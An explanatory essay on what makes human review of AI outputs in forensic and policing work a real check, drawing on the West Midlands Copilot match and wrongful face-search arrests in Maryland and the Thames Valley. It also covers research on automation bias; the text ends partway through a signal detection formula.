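# Human review of AI outputs in forensic work: what makes it a real check

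## What human review of AI output is, and when it counts as active

Forensic work uses scientific and technical methods to investigate crime and prepare evidence for court. Police forces, laboratories and independent examiners now use artificial intelligence (AI) to search databases of faces and fingerprints, sort the contents of seized phones and computers, help analysts interpret DNA, and summarise or draft case papers. These systems all make mistakes, which can lead investigators to the wrong person or cause them to miss evidence that would have cleared a suspect. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a person looks at the output before anyone acts on it.

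A "human in the loop" is a person who must act on or approve an AI output before anyone uses it. The term doesn't specify how well that person checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the idea to three fields. In aviation the human had to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons the human had to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning the human supplied feedback for further training. A forensic reviewer usually has to both prevent harm and authorise the result, but may only be able to do the second. For example, a reviewer can take responsibility for a face match without being able to tell whether it is right. There is little evidence on how often reviewers can tell. A survey of AI in cyber investigations, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), describes human oversight as the safeguard that people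 in that field propose most and evaluate least.

### Four uses of AI and where the reviewer stands

The mistakes a reviewer can catch depend on the material they are given. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves an AI agent's high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the plan's details. The same is true of much simpler tools.

When a detective has a still from a shop camera, face search software can compare it with stored photographs and return a candidate list, which is a ranked set of possible matches. In 2016 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that the FBI's system returned between 2 and 50 candidates, depending on the user's request. Analysts in the FBI's own face unit then reviewed the photographs manually and passed at most the top one or two to agents. The analyst therefore decides which candidates become leads,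 and sees the still, the ranked faces and often a confidence score, a number the tool gives an output to express similarity or certainty. The score can be read as the probability that the output is correct only if someone has shown that it is. Software set to return the twenty nearest faces will return twenty even if the person in the still is not in the database.

The analyst may choose a lookalike, producing a false match, or miss the right person, who may be absent from the list or ranked 30th, lower than anyone looked. According to GAO, before deployment the FBI had tested how often its system placed the right person anywhere in a list of 50, which is much easier than placing them in the top two. The US Department of Justice advises agencies to treat candidates only as investigative leads, never as the sole basis for an identification or probable cause, and to review the top candidates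 manually before focusing on one. The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) distinguishes the search from facial comparison, in which a trained person examines two images side by side, and holds that neither gives a positive identification. Fingerprint searches also return candidates for an examiner to compare.

When software sorts seized files, the reviewer may see only the items it flags. Suppose a laptop holds 200,000 images, and a classifier (software that has learnt from labelled examples to assign items to categories) marks 900 of them as possibly showing weapons. If the examiner opens only those 900, a toy gun among them takes a few seconds to rule out, but a photograph of the actual weapon among the other 199,100 will be missed, and the case may fail as a result. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026)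 lists emails, chat logs, social network posts, photographs and sensor data among the material that investigators now sort in this way. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026), who ran a working session at the digital forensics conference DFRWS, count classifying documents and emails among the real uses of AI, but hold that it should not decide whether an image depicts a child.

DNA software produces a number, and the number is easy to misread. A swab from a knife handle may carry DNA from three people, whose signals overlap on the chart that the laboratory instrument produces. Probabilistic genotyping software models the overlap and calculates a likelihood ratio:

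LR = P(findings, if the suspect contributed) ÷ P(findings, if an unknown person contributed instead)

Guidance on DNA reports from OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, presents this ratio as the value of the comparison. The ratio is not the probability that the suspect left the DNA. Suppose the ratio is 10,000 and, before the test, the suspect and 100,000 other people were all equally likely to have left the DNA. The odds that the suspect left it are then 10,000 to 100,000, a probability of about 9 per cent. The analyst supplies assumptions, such as the number of contributors, and sees both the chart and the ratio. The software may produce a ratio that strongly supports including someone who never touched the knife, or weakly supports including someone who did.

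The FBI's *Quality Assurance Standards for DNA Databasing Laboratories* (2025) classify such programs as interpretation software, a tool to assist the analyst, but the analyst's role varies. For samples from known people, the standards describe an instrument that produces a DNA profile from a swab and leaves the interpretation and a technical review to an analyst. They also describe a fully automated version in which software also interprets the data, without human intervention.

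When a language model (software that generates text in response to a written instruction) does the work, the reviewer comes in only at the very end. An officer asks for a one-page summary of a ninety-minute interview and receives finished prose. The summary may contain an invented fact, such as the colour of a car that nobody mentioned. It may also omit an important one, such as that the witness first described a much taller man. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) stress omission, because a text can mislead even if no statement in it is false.

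Relins and Birks go further in their argument about policing. A match score or a risk score is a bounded output, which a reviewer can weigh against wider knowledge of the case. A summary does analytical work that the reviewer would otherwise do. To find an error in it, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out again, in which case the tool saves no work. Relins and Birks conclude that forces should pause operational use of general-purpose models until there is evidence on how they behave in particular policing tasks. The argument is strongest for omitted facts, because the summary contains nothing about them to check. It is weaker for invented facts, because looking for one sentence in a transcript takes less time than summarizing the transcript. A quick review can therefore be useless for finding omissions even when it is fairly good at catching inventions.

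### Validation, technical review and signature

An agency that describes an AI output as "checked" may have any of several activities in mind, and they protect against different things.

Validation is a check on the tool, done before casework. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), the statutory code of practice for England and Wales, defines it as providing objective evidence that a method is fit for its specific purpose, with its limitations properly understood. In practice, a laboratory runs the method on material for which it already knows the right answers. If a tool is right in 99 trials out of 100, that is useful evidence about the tool, but it doesn't show whether the tool is right in a particular case. The Regulator requires validation for off-the-shelf software whose operation affects results, but accepts ordinary office programs that do not directly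 contribute to results as suitable for general use. An AI drafting assistant inside a word processor is hard to classify under this rule, because the word processor is an ordinary office program but the assistant's text may shape the reported opinion.

Technical review checks the work done in a particular case. The FBI defines it as an evaluation of notes, data and other documents to ensure that the scientific conclusions have an appropriate and sufficient basis, and requires the reviewer to be a current or former qualified analyst. The nearest equivalent in England and Wales is peer review. The Forensic Science Regulator defines this as covering all of the analytical work but not analysing the items again. This limit matters when AI has shaped the first examination, because a peer reviewer who reads that fourteen features agree between two fingerprints can test the reasoning from those features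 but may not discover that three of them are not there.

For that purpose the code has a separate procedure, the critical finding check. It applies to findings that weigh heavily in the opinion and that cannot be repeated, or on which another competent practitioner might differ. Fingerprint comparison is one of the code's examples. The second practitioner may see the original finding or work blind. The Regulator requires a blind check where the finding rests on experience rather than on direct objective data, or where no other substantive quality control exists. When AI is part of the process, a blind check should be a second examination by someone who knows neither the first examiner's conclusion nor the AI's, because a checker who knows which candidate the software ranked first already has an answer in mind.

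A signature shows that somebody authorised the result, but not how thoroughly they reviewed it or how much of the opinion came from AI. The review may have been a searching technical one, or only an administrative one, which the FBI defines as a check for consistency with laboratory policies and for editorial correctness. A false match on a properly completed form passes an administrative review. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language model applications, similarly distinguishes ceremonial sign-off from substantive review, which examines evidence, uncertainty and reasoning. It warns that reviewer overload and fluent output turn substantive review into ceremonial sign-off. Gary Pugh, then Forensic Science Regulator, asked in slides for a 2024 talk, *Using AI in forensic science*, whether practitioners are in control, and whether expert opinion is becoming a joint product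 of human and artificial intelligence or entirely a product of AI.

### Active and nominal review

Review is active when the reviewer has the skill, time, information and authority to reject the output, and examines evidence that could show that it is wrong. Review is nominal when the reviewer would have approved the output whether it was right or wrong.

An agency can tell whether human review is active by comparing two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that they reject by mistake. If the two are equal, the review does not distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones. For example, a reviewer who rejects one in ten outputs at random, without checking any, has a catch rate of 10 per cent. An agency can measure the catch rate by planting known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among real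 or test work.

Expertise alone does not ensure that reviewers accept false outputs less often than true ones. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* cites a study in which expert reviewers accepted fabricated cyber threat reports as genuine at the same rate as authentic ones. The study had only ten reviewers and the fabricated reports were adversarial, so it is weak evidence about unintentional errors by a forensic tool, but it does show that review by a panel of experts can be nominal.

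One cause is automation bias, the reviewer's tendency to give a machine's answer more weight than the evidence warrants. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), following psychologists who studied the bias in the 1990s, describes an automated recommendation taking the place of vigilant reasoning. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which the reviewer accepts a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which the reviewer misses something because the tool did not flag it. The analyst who forwards the top-ranked lookalike makes an error of commission, the examiner who never opens the unflagged photographs makes an error of omission, and an officer who trusts a summary can make both.

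Other causes are organisational. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. An examiner with twenty seconds per item and no access to the original recording is in that position, however sceptical they are. They would need more time and the recording, because training against bias would not help.

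### What a reviewer needs

Niki Osborne argues in the May 2026 essay *Why Forensic Science Needs to Protect Human Intelligence* that people must have capability, authority, time, training and information to challenge a tool. Osborne researches cognitive bias and human factors at the New Zealand Institute for Public Health and Forensic Science, but did not test this argument by experiment.

Active review requires capability, training, information, time and authority. An analyst who can't compare faces unaided can only agree with the ranking. A competent DNA analyst who hasn't been trained in the particular tool may not know which mixtures it handles badly. An officer who has only the summary of an interview lacks the information to check it, and an officer who must review forty summaries before lunch lacks the time, even with the interviews available. Authority means that the reviewer can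 override the output, by rejecting or changing it, and that the decision stands. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* rightly adds organisational protection to a very similar list, since a reviewer who has to argue about delays after every override will soon make fewer of them.

Osborne also requires that the reviewer be able to explain how the tool influenced the work. Memory is unreliable for this, because an examiner who looked at the software's first candidate before studying the crime-scene mark may sincerely believe that the mark alone led to the conclusion. The explanation therefore depends on a review record, meaning the notes, logs and saved outputs that show what the AI produced, what the reviewer examined, and what the reviewer decided and why.

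A reviewer may have everything on Osborne's list and still not examine the output. Anyone judging a review, including their own, can therefore ask what in it would have revealed the error if the output had been wrong. The answer has to name something that would have come out differently. An experienced analyst's approval is not enough, because the analyst might have approved a wrong output too. For a face search, the resemblance between the two faces is a weak answer, since the software selects lookalikes and a wrong candidate would very probably look similar as well. A better answer is corroboration, which is evidence for the conclusion that does not come from the AI output. A till receipt or phone records, for example, could place the person at the scene or elsewhere. For the laptop, the answer might be a random sample of the unflagged images, if it was large enough to turn up the kind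 of file at issue. For the knife, it might be a second analyst who judged the number of contributors from the chart before seeing the ratio. For the interview summary, a reviewer who compared each sentence with the transcript would have found the invented car, but only someone who read or listened to the whole interview would have found the taller man.

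## How "a human checked it" can conceal missing controls

A police force can truthfully say that a person checked an AI output even if nobody took a step that would have stopped a wrong one. Three cases, from the English Midlands, Maryland and the Thames Valley, are documented well enough to show who saw the output, what they compared it with and which step was missing. The evidence is uneven. An inspectorate and a parliamentary committee investigated the first case, the arrested woman's lawyers wrote the main account of the second, and the third rests largely on press reports and the arrested man's recollection.

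### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv with no away supporters in the ground. The safety advisory group that Birmingham City Council convenes for sports grounds had advised excluding them, on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. Sir Andy Cooke, then head of the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, examined the evidence behind that recommendation in a letter to the Home Secretary dated 14 January 2026, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

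The force's written report to the group listed Maccabi's most recent UK match as a game against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Someone from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the statement came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The interviewee called it an AI hallucination, meaning a false statement that a language model generates as if it were fact.

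The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later wrote to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee that the force's intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September 2025 and that the silver commander received the result by email the same day (Guildford, 2026). (In British policing, a gold commander is in charge of an operation's strategy and a silver commander is in charge of the plan.) The match then went into the silver commander's plan, and the intelligence manager presented it at the first gold meeting on 17 September. A football officer had also searched Google, but Guildford does not report what that search returned.

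Other AI material also reached the advisory group through the gold commander's letter of 10 October. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that the letter contained questionable claims about disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played Ajax there in November 2024, and that some of them came from an AI search.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Place of the AI material |
|---|---|---|
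| 5 September | Intelligence manager searches with Copilot | The invented match enters the planning |
| 17 September | First gold meeting | Intelligence manager briefs the match to commanders |
| 7 October | Silver commander briefs the advisory group orally | Cooke found no material inaccuracy in this briefing |
| 10 October | Gold commander writes to the group's chair | Letter includes claims from an AI search |
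| 16 October | Second oral briefing; the group advises barring away fans | Briefing does not repeat the letter's inaccuracies |
| 24 October | Group meets again and receives the written report | Report includes the invented match and other false claims, some of them AI-generated |

The written report can't have caused the original ban, because the group had already decided on it eight days earlier. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against police in England and Wales, says the report underpinned the ban, but that could be true only of the decision to keep it. The AI material still had some bearing on the outcome. The chair had the letter of 10 October before the decisive meeting, and Cooke thought the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they made their recommendation.

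Nobody appears to have checked the West Ham match against a list of West Ham's results, which would have disproved it within a minute. Officers did have good sources for much of the rest. The report described Maccabi fans throwing members of the public into the river in Amsterdam, but the official Dutch reports, which the force had already assessed, recorded one person thrown into a canal, a Maccabi supporter. The report also said that 5,000 Dutch police officers were deployed. The force's own records and the gold commander's letter two weeks before put the number at about 2,000, and Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. The inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch had told the force, partly because an officer had thrown away his handwritten notes of the call.

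Cooke attributed the slant of the force's assessment to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing expectations. That helps explain the exaggerations about Amsterdam, all of which made Maccabi's fans look more dangerous. It explains the West Ham match less well, since a fixture two years earlier gave no indication of how the fans behaved. The match probably stayed in the assessment because it looked like a routine detail.

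The force had people whose job included testing such material. But Cooke found that some of the report's contents had not passed through the dedicated intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing it. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on. The silver commander still sent the report with approval from the most senior level of the force. A chief officer reading a finished report has no obvious reason to look up a football result. The intelligence unit might not have looked it up either, because the intelligence manager had supplied the match, and someone there would have had to ask where the manager's answer came from.

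Guildford's statements about the source changed over six weeks. On 1 December he told the Home Affairs Committee that the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and attributed the match to Google. He said he learnt about Copilot on 9 January. The committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it, but found that others in the force had disclosed the AI use internally by his second appearance. It criticised his lack of curiosity after members had asked him directly about AI. It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

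The chief constable was therefore vouching for a document without knowing that parts of it were AI output. He could not have applied a rule that a person must review all such output unless the material had been labelled as AI output from the intelligence manager's search through to the final report.

### Six months in jail after a face search

The label disappeared in a similar way in the case of Kimberlee Williams. The main source is ACLU (2026), a 14 April letter from the American Civil Liberties Union to the police chief of Anne Arundel County, Maryland. The ACLU represents Williams and wants an apology and policy changes, so the letter is an advocate's account and does not give the detective's side, but it quotes the memos, emails and police reports it relies on.

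In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars from their accounts. An investigator for the bank, SunTrust, obtained stills from a security camera. On 3 March 2020, he wrote to police in Montgomery County that an alert on Crimedex, a network investigators use to share information about crimes, had produced Williams's name "using facial recognition software". He wrote that a comparison of her old arrest photographs with the stills had then identified her.

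Ten days later he wrote to a detective in Anne Arundel County about a withdrawal there. In this memo he said only that "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams". He did not mention the software, who ran it, which still image they used or how many other candidates the search returned. A reader would naturally take the sentence to mean that somebody who knew Williams had recognised her.

The detective copied the bank investigator's sentence into her police report. She added that Williams had previous arrests for writing bad cheques, and that a side-by-side comparison of photographs supported the identification. On 8 April she applied for charges, using the same wording.

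The ACLU argues that the comparison confirmed only that the software had found a similar face. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detective says "same person" for 95 out of 100 true matches, and also for 80 out of 100 innocent people whom face search software selected because they resemble the culprit. The likelihood ratio for her judgement is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. If there was a 50 per cent chance that the software had found the right woman before the detective looked, her judgement raises it to 54 per cent. Now suppose that the suspect came from a tip unrelated to her appearance, and that the detective would say "same person" for only 5 out of 100 innocent people found that way. The ratio is then 19, and the same judgement raises the probability from 50 per cent to 95 per cent. Even if the detective is equally careful in both cases, her comparison is worth much less in the first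 because the software has already removed the people who look different.

On 20 April a Montgomery County detective sent an email, copied to his colleague in Anne Arundel, saying that he was unsure how the bank had identified Williams and would need "a separate verification". According to the ACLU, the Anne Arundel detective appears to have made no further inquiry. The email came twelve days after she applied for charges, too late to improve the application, but someone could have checked the identification and asked for the warrant to be withdrawn during the next fourteen months. Montgomery County did not avoid the mistake either, since it kept its own case against Williams open until October 2021.

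Guards found the warrant on 23 June 2021, when Williams went with her daughter on a food delivery to a military base in Oklahoma. She spent 23 days in jail there and more than five months in jail in Maryland, a state she had never been to before. Prosecutors in the three counties dropped their cases, the last on 17 December.

The missing step was checking whether Williams could have been at the bank. The detective had records that linked her to Oklahoma and Ohio and showed no contact with Maryland, but the application for charges mentioned arrests "in several different jurisdictions" and named only one, in Oklahoma. Williams's Facebook posts recorded her location in Oklahoma during the relevant period, and the ACLU points out that bank transactions and phone location data could also have shown where she was. The bank's memo also mentioned a fraudulent cheque payable to someone with no connection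 to the affected accounts, but the ACLU found no record that anybody had followed this lead.

### "Own visual assessment"

In the third case, Thames Valley Police knew that software had produced the lead, and defended the arrest by pointing to the people who looked at the lead afterwards. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton in January 2026. The force suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. The BBC's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing* dates the arrest to 7 January, while *Automated facial recognition software*, published by Doughty Street Chambers, the barristers' chambers handling his claim for damages, dates it to 8 January.

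The force had searched for the burglar's face among about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. Choudhury's photograph was there because police had arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and had then released him without further action. The search matched him with the man in the CCTV footage, and investigating officers looked at the images and decided he was the same man.

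Choudhury disagrees with them about almost every feature except the curly hair. He says the man in the footage looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. When police came to his door, he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but they took him into custody and held him for nearly ten hours. He says officers at the station laughed when he asked whether the man looked anything like him, and that the officers who came to interview him said they could tell from the pictures that he was not the suspect.

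If Choudhury's account is right, simply looking at the two images was enough to clear him, and investigators had already done that before the arrest. The most likely difference is that the first officers were considering a face the software had just offered as a match, while the later ones had Choudhury in front of them and no particular reason to defend the choice. This is a guess about their state of mind, but it would explain how the same comparison could lead to different conclusions. His work meetings were a better test than either comparison because the software had no influence on where he spent the day. Investigators might have been able to check them before the arrest by phoning his employer.

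Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson said the arrest rested on the "investigating officers' own visual assessment" after a face search match, and that racial profiling had not influenced it. The force had also told Choudhury that the arrest might have resulted from bias in the technology. Both statements can be true, since software can make a biased selection and officers can then agree with it. In that case, the officers' assessment was not independent of the software, and it gave them little reason to suspect Choudhury beyond the software's match.

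The weakness of that defence is more serious because the algorithm's error rate differs by race. Doughty Street Chambers cites a December 2025 report by the National Physical Laboratory, which measured the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a candidate. At certain settings, the rate was 0.04 per cent for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for black subjects. For black women it was 9.9 per cent. In 1,000 such searches, reviewers would face about 40 false candidates if the subjects were Asian and fewer than one if they were white. If reviewers wrongly accept the same proportion of false candidates from each group, the hundredfold difference will remain in the resulting arrests.

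Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, responded to the tests by saying it was "more by luck than design" that no individual was known to have been harmed. Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, replies that with this arrest the luck ran out. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor and has an interest in saying so, but the arrest did come within weeks of the commissioners' statement. An officer nevertheless told Choudhury that his case did not need to be raised for wider learning within the force, because a strategic review of facial recognition was already under way.

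That review suggests the misunderstanding extends beyond one force. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting, inspectors found in November that some investigators did not know that face search results were intelligence rather than evidence, and that some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. They also found that officers had relied too heavily on the results in a small number of cases. This finding describes how the failure happens but does not give a rate.

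### Can people do the oversight that policies assign to them?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in public agencies, and compared the role these policies give people with experimental research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people are often unable to provide this oversight because they defer to bad advice, override good advice, and have difficulty telling the two apart.

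Requiring oversight that does not work makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to adopt, and lets the agency and the vendor shift responsibility for its mistakes to front-line staff. Green would therefore shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, before putting the tool into service. The public would then be able to examine that justification.

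His claim about inability fits the two photo comparisons reasonably well. Officers had to tell a culprit from somebody whom software had selected for looking like the culprit, which is hard, and being told to take care doesn't make it much easier. Yet the police in those cases could also have investigated where the suspect had been, and nothing suggests they were incapable of that. The claim fits the West Midlands case even less well, because any officer could have looked up the West Ham match. The force failed to do so because it was nobody's particular job, and because the people approving the report didn't know they had reason to.

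The remedy depends on why the check fails. If people can't perform a check, the agency should drop the check or the tool. If they can but nobody has told them what to compare the output with, a specific instruction might be enough. Unlike "review the match", the instruction "establish where the suspect was on the day, from a source other than the photographs" is specific enough for a detective to follow and a supervisor to enforce.

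Green's point about legitimacy is strongest in the Choudhury case. Under national guidance, police were supposed to treat matches as intelligence, not fact, and the force could present the officers' look at the images as the deciding human judgement. In the Williams case, Anne Arundel County had no facial recognition policy to lend legitimacy, but the detective's comparison still made the lead appear confirmed. The county has since adopted a policy under which search results count only as leads. The ACLU doubts that this will be enough, because police had received the same warning in most of the known wrongful arrests based on the technology. It wants a rule that no visual identification made after a face search counts as independent evidence.

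The tool in the West Midlands case was apparently unauthorised, so no oversight policy had made its use seem acceptable. The force has since blocked all access to Copilot, according to LBC, but that would not catch an unlabelled answer from another tool. The inspectorate's final report went further. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) lists among the report's recommendations that chief constables put robust quality assurance in place for AI-assisted intelligence, and that members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI and treat AI-generated material as always requiring human verification.

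Declaration would address the fault that let the invented match through. The verification rule is closer to the kind Green criticises, because it gives people a task without first establishing that they can do it. People can plainly check a football result, but it is much less obvious that they can check a summary of several long police reports in Dutch, and the same rule covers both.

### Who takes the blame

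In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the shifting of responsibility onto human operators after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a collision and protect the driver. She argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. When something goes wrong, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what the system did, and the system's reputation survives. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused on the operators' errors and gave less attention to how automation had shaped their situation.

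The IOPC's August 2026 update on the West Midlands case does not fit this theory, under which the person who ran the Copilot search should carry most of the blame. The IOPC has notified a staff member that they are under investigation for possible gross misconduct, because they allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has given the same notice to Guildford, for possibly failing to ensure proper scrutiny of the report, and to a senior officer who played a lead role in compiling it. Two more senior officers are under investigation for possible misconduct. The notices do not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow, and the balance of blame could change, but so far the investigation extends up the chain of command.

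The staff member also had more control than the operators in Elish's examples. Pilots in a failing aircraft have minutes or seconds to understand what the automation has done, whereas the invented match was in the force's plans for seven weeks before it reached the written report. It is therefore at least partly fair to blame people for not checking it. There is even some risk of blaming people too little, because calling the falsehood an "AI hallucination" attributes it to the software and can draw attention away from the officers who exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam despite contrary evidence in the Dutch reports they had.

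Elish's idea fits the Williams case better in one respect. The ACLU can name the detective who compared the photographs and the bank investigator who sent her the lead, but it describes whoever ran the face search only as "an unknown entity", so nobody can ask that person which still they used or how many candidates they passed over. The people closest to the arrest are the easiest to identify, and for that reason alone they will attract most of the criticism. Still, the detective had the authority to investigate further and had records that should have prompted her to do so.

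Thames Valley Police used human judgement differently again. It attributed the arrest to its officers' visual assessment, which protected its use of the technology. It then defended what the officers had done, so they were not blamed and, as far as the public statements show, faced no penalty. Choudhury bore the consequences, as Williams did in Maryland. Choudhury now has a second set of custody photographs on police systems and fears that they will produce further matches.

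### The reply that examiners make mistakes too

Some people, including makers of forensic software, object that critics hold AI to a standard of perfection that no human examiner meets. Brandon Epstein, a former police detective who works for the forensic software company Magnet Forensics, makes this argument about digital forensics in *We're holding AI to a standard to which we've never held humans*. He writes that investigators do not always find every relevant file on a device, and that two of them examining the same data may find different items. Fatigue, bias and the volume of material all cause mistakes, yet courts routinely rely on investigators' opinions. Lawyers ask a human witness about training and experience in general terms, but want to know about an AI tool's source code and training data.

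Much of this is right. An agency deciding whether to adopt a tool should compare its staff's results with and without it, and a tool that makes mistakes can still improve them. Refusing the tool also does harm if examiners then miss evidence that would have cleared someone. The West Midlands report partly supports Epstein, because people were responsible for at least some of its falsehoods, so a ban on AI would not have made it accurate. Guildford, for instance, called the figure of 5,000 Dutch officers a "professional assumption".

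Evidence that a tool outperforms an unaided examiner doesn't show that anyone is checking the tool. Suppose that examiners working alone miss 20 per cent of the relevant files on a laptop and that a classifier misses 10 per cent. If an agency adopts the classifier and its examiners open only the files it flags, the agency will miss half as many relevant files. That may be an excellent reason to adopt the classifier, but the examiners still catch none of the files it misses, and it would be false to tell a court that they had checked for them. The agency should defend the tool on its measured performance, without citing the examiner's signature.

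The reply also assumes that a tool leaves the human task unchanged, which is false in face searching. Without software, a Maryland detective would have had no reason to look at a photograph of a woman in Oklahoma, and a Thames Valley officer would have been very unlikely to pick Choudhury's picture out of 19 million. The search gave each of them an unusually convincing wrong answer. The rate at which officers misidentify suspects found by ordinary enquiry is therefore a poor guide to how often they will misidentify suspects found by face search. Software errors can also affect more cases. One officer's poor eye for faces affects only that officer's cases, but any bias in the algorithm behind the Choudhury match affects forces across the UK, for which it runs about 25,000 searches a month.

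Epstein proposes measuring AI error rates by running the tools on datasets whose contents are already known, which is sound. He also writes that there is no research on how completely human investigators find relevant data, and that measuring their error rates in the field is not really feasible. Both claims look too pessimistic, since a laboratory could give its examiners the same known datasets. They are also hard to reconcile with his conclusion that experienced investigators should validate the tools' output and remain at the centre of the work, because nobody can tell how much protection that validation provides without knowing how often investigators are wrong.

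## Judging the evidence before seeing the AI's answer

The Thames Valley officers who compared Alvi Choudhury's photograph with the burglary footage already knew that software had matched the two. Experiments with fingerprints and faces have found that this kind of knowledge can change how similar two images look and what a reviewer concludes from them. The remedy is for the reviewer to examine the evidence and write down a judgement before learning what the AI concluded. Researchers have documented the problem much more thoroughly than they have tested this remedy.

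### How ranks and scores steer a comparison

The most realistic experiment took place during normal casework. In a report to the US National Institute of Justice, Dror and Wertheim describe giving 23 examiners candidate lists from a fingerprint search system. The examiners worked through a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. The researchers put the matching print in some of the lists and varied its position. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners spent longer on the print at the top of a list and identified it as a match more often, whether or not it was one.

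The examiners' habit was sensible, because good software usually ranks the right print near the top and concentrating there saves time. But it does harm when the right print is further down or absent, which is when the software most needs checking.

Stewart and Kukucka, psychologists at Towson University, tested how confidence scores affect face comparisons. They asked 149 people recruited online to act as facial examiners. Each participant compared a surveillance image of an armed robber with three candidates that face search software had supposedly returned, with scores of 98, 90 and 84. The researchers had assigned the scores at random, and all three candidates were presumably innocent. On a similarity scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with the score of 98 at 4.21 on average, compared with 3.58 for the one with 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84.

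The scores did not change whom participants chose. Of the 110 who picked somebody, 34.5 per cent chose the candidate scored 98, 31.8 per cent the one scored 90 and 33.6 per cent the one scored 84. The paper still concludes that automation bias impeded identification, which is more than this result supports. All three scores were high, so participants may have taken even 84 as an endorsement. About three-quarters of participants accused an innocent man, but the experiment had no group that saw the faces without scores, so it can't show how much the scores contributed to those accusations.

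An anonymous peer reviewer of Stewart and Kukucka's paper also pointed out that the participants had no training, each did the task only once, and the robber was never among the candidates, so the experiment could not show whether a score helps people find the right man. Only 21 participants made fewer than two mistakes on a six-item attention check, and the researchers kept the rest in the analysis. Stewart and Kukucka reply that real searches produce longer lists and closer lookalikes, which should make the bias worse.

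Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, reproduced the search system that Italian police use. They asked 180 untrained people to study a face for five seconds and then look for it in a larger set of 50 candidates. Some participants saw similarity percentages, others saw the percentages with an instruction to ignore them, and the rest saw none. Overall, the percentages had no significant effect on accuracy.

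The result was less reassuring for people who viewed the candidates one at a time. When the right face was absent, they wrongly picked someone from 24 per cent of the lists without percentages, 44 per cent of the lists with percentages, and 52 per cent when they were shown the percentages but told to ignore them. Each group had only 20 people and the pattern was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that an agency should remove the percentages from the screen instead of relying on reviewers to ignore them.

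### How a suggested answer moves the threshold

A simple label of "same person" or "different people" has a clearer effect on reviewers than a score. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper test with twelve difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw each pair labelled with what they believed was a computer's or another person's decision. The researchers swapped the labels between versions of the test, so every pair appeared with both labels. When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly called them the same 25 per cent of the time if the label said "same" and 17 per cent of the time if it said "different". Without a label, the figure was 19 per cent.

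The labels might have distracted volunteers from the faces, or they might have changed how much resemblance a volunteer required before answering "same". Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, can separate the two. Let H be the share of true matches that people accept, F the share of false matches that they accept, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then:

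sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

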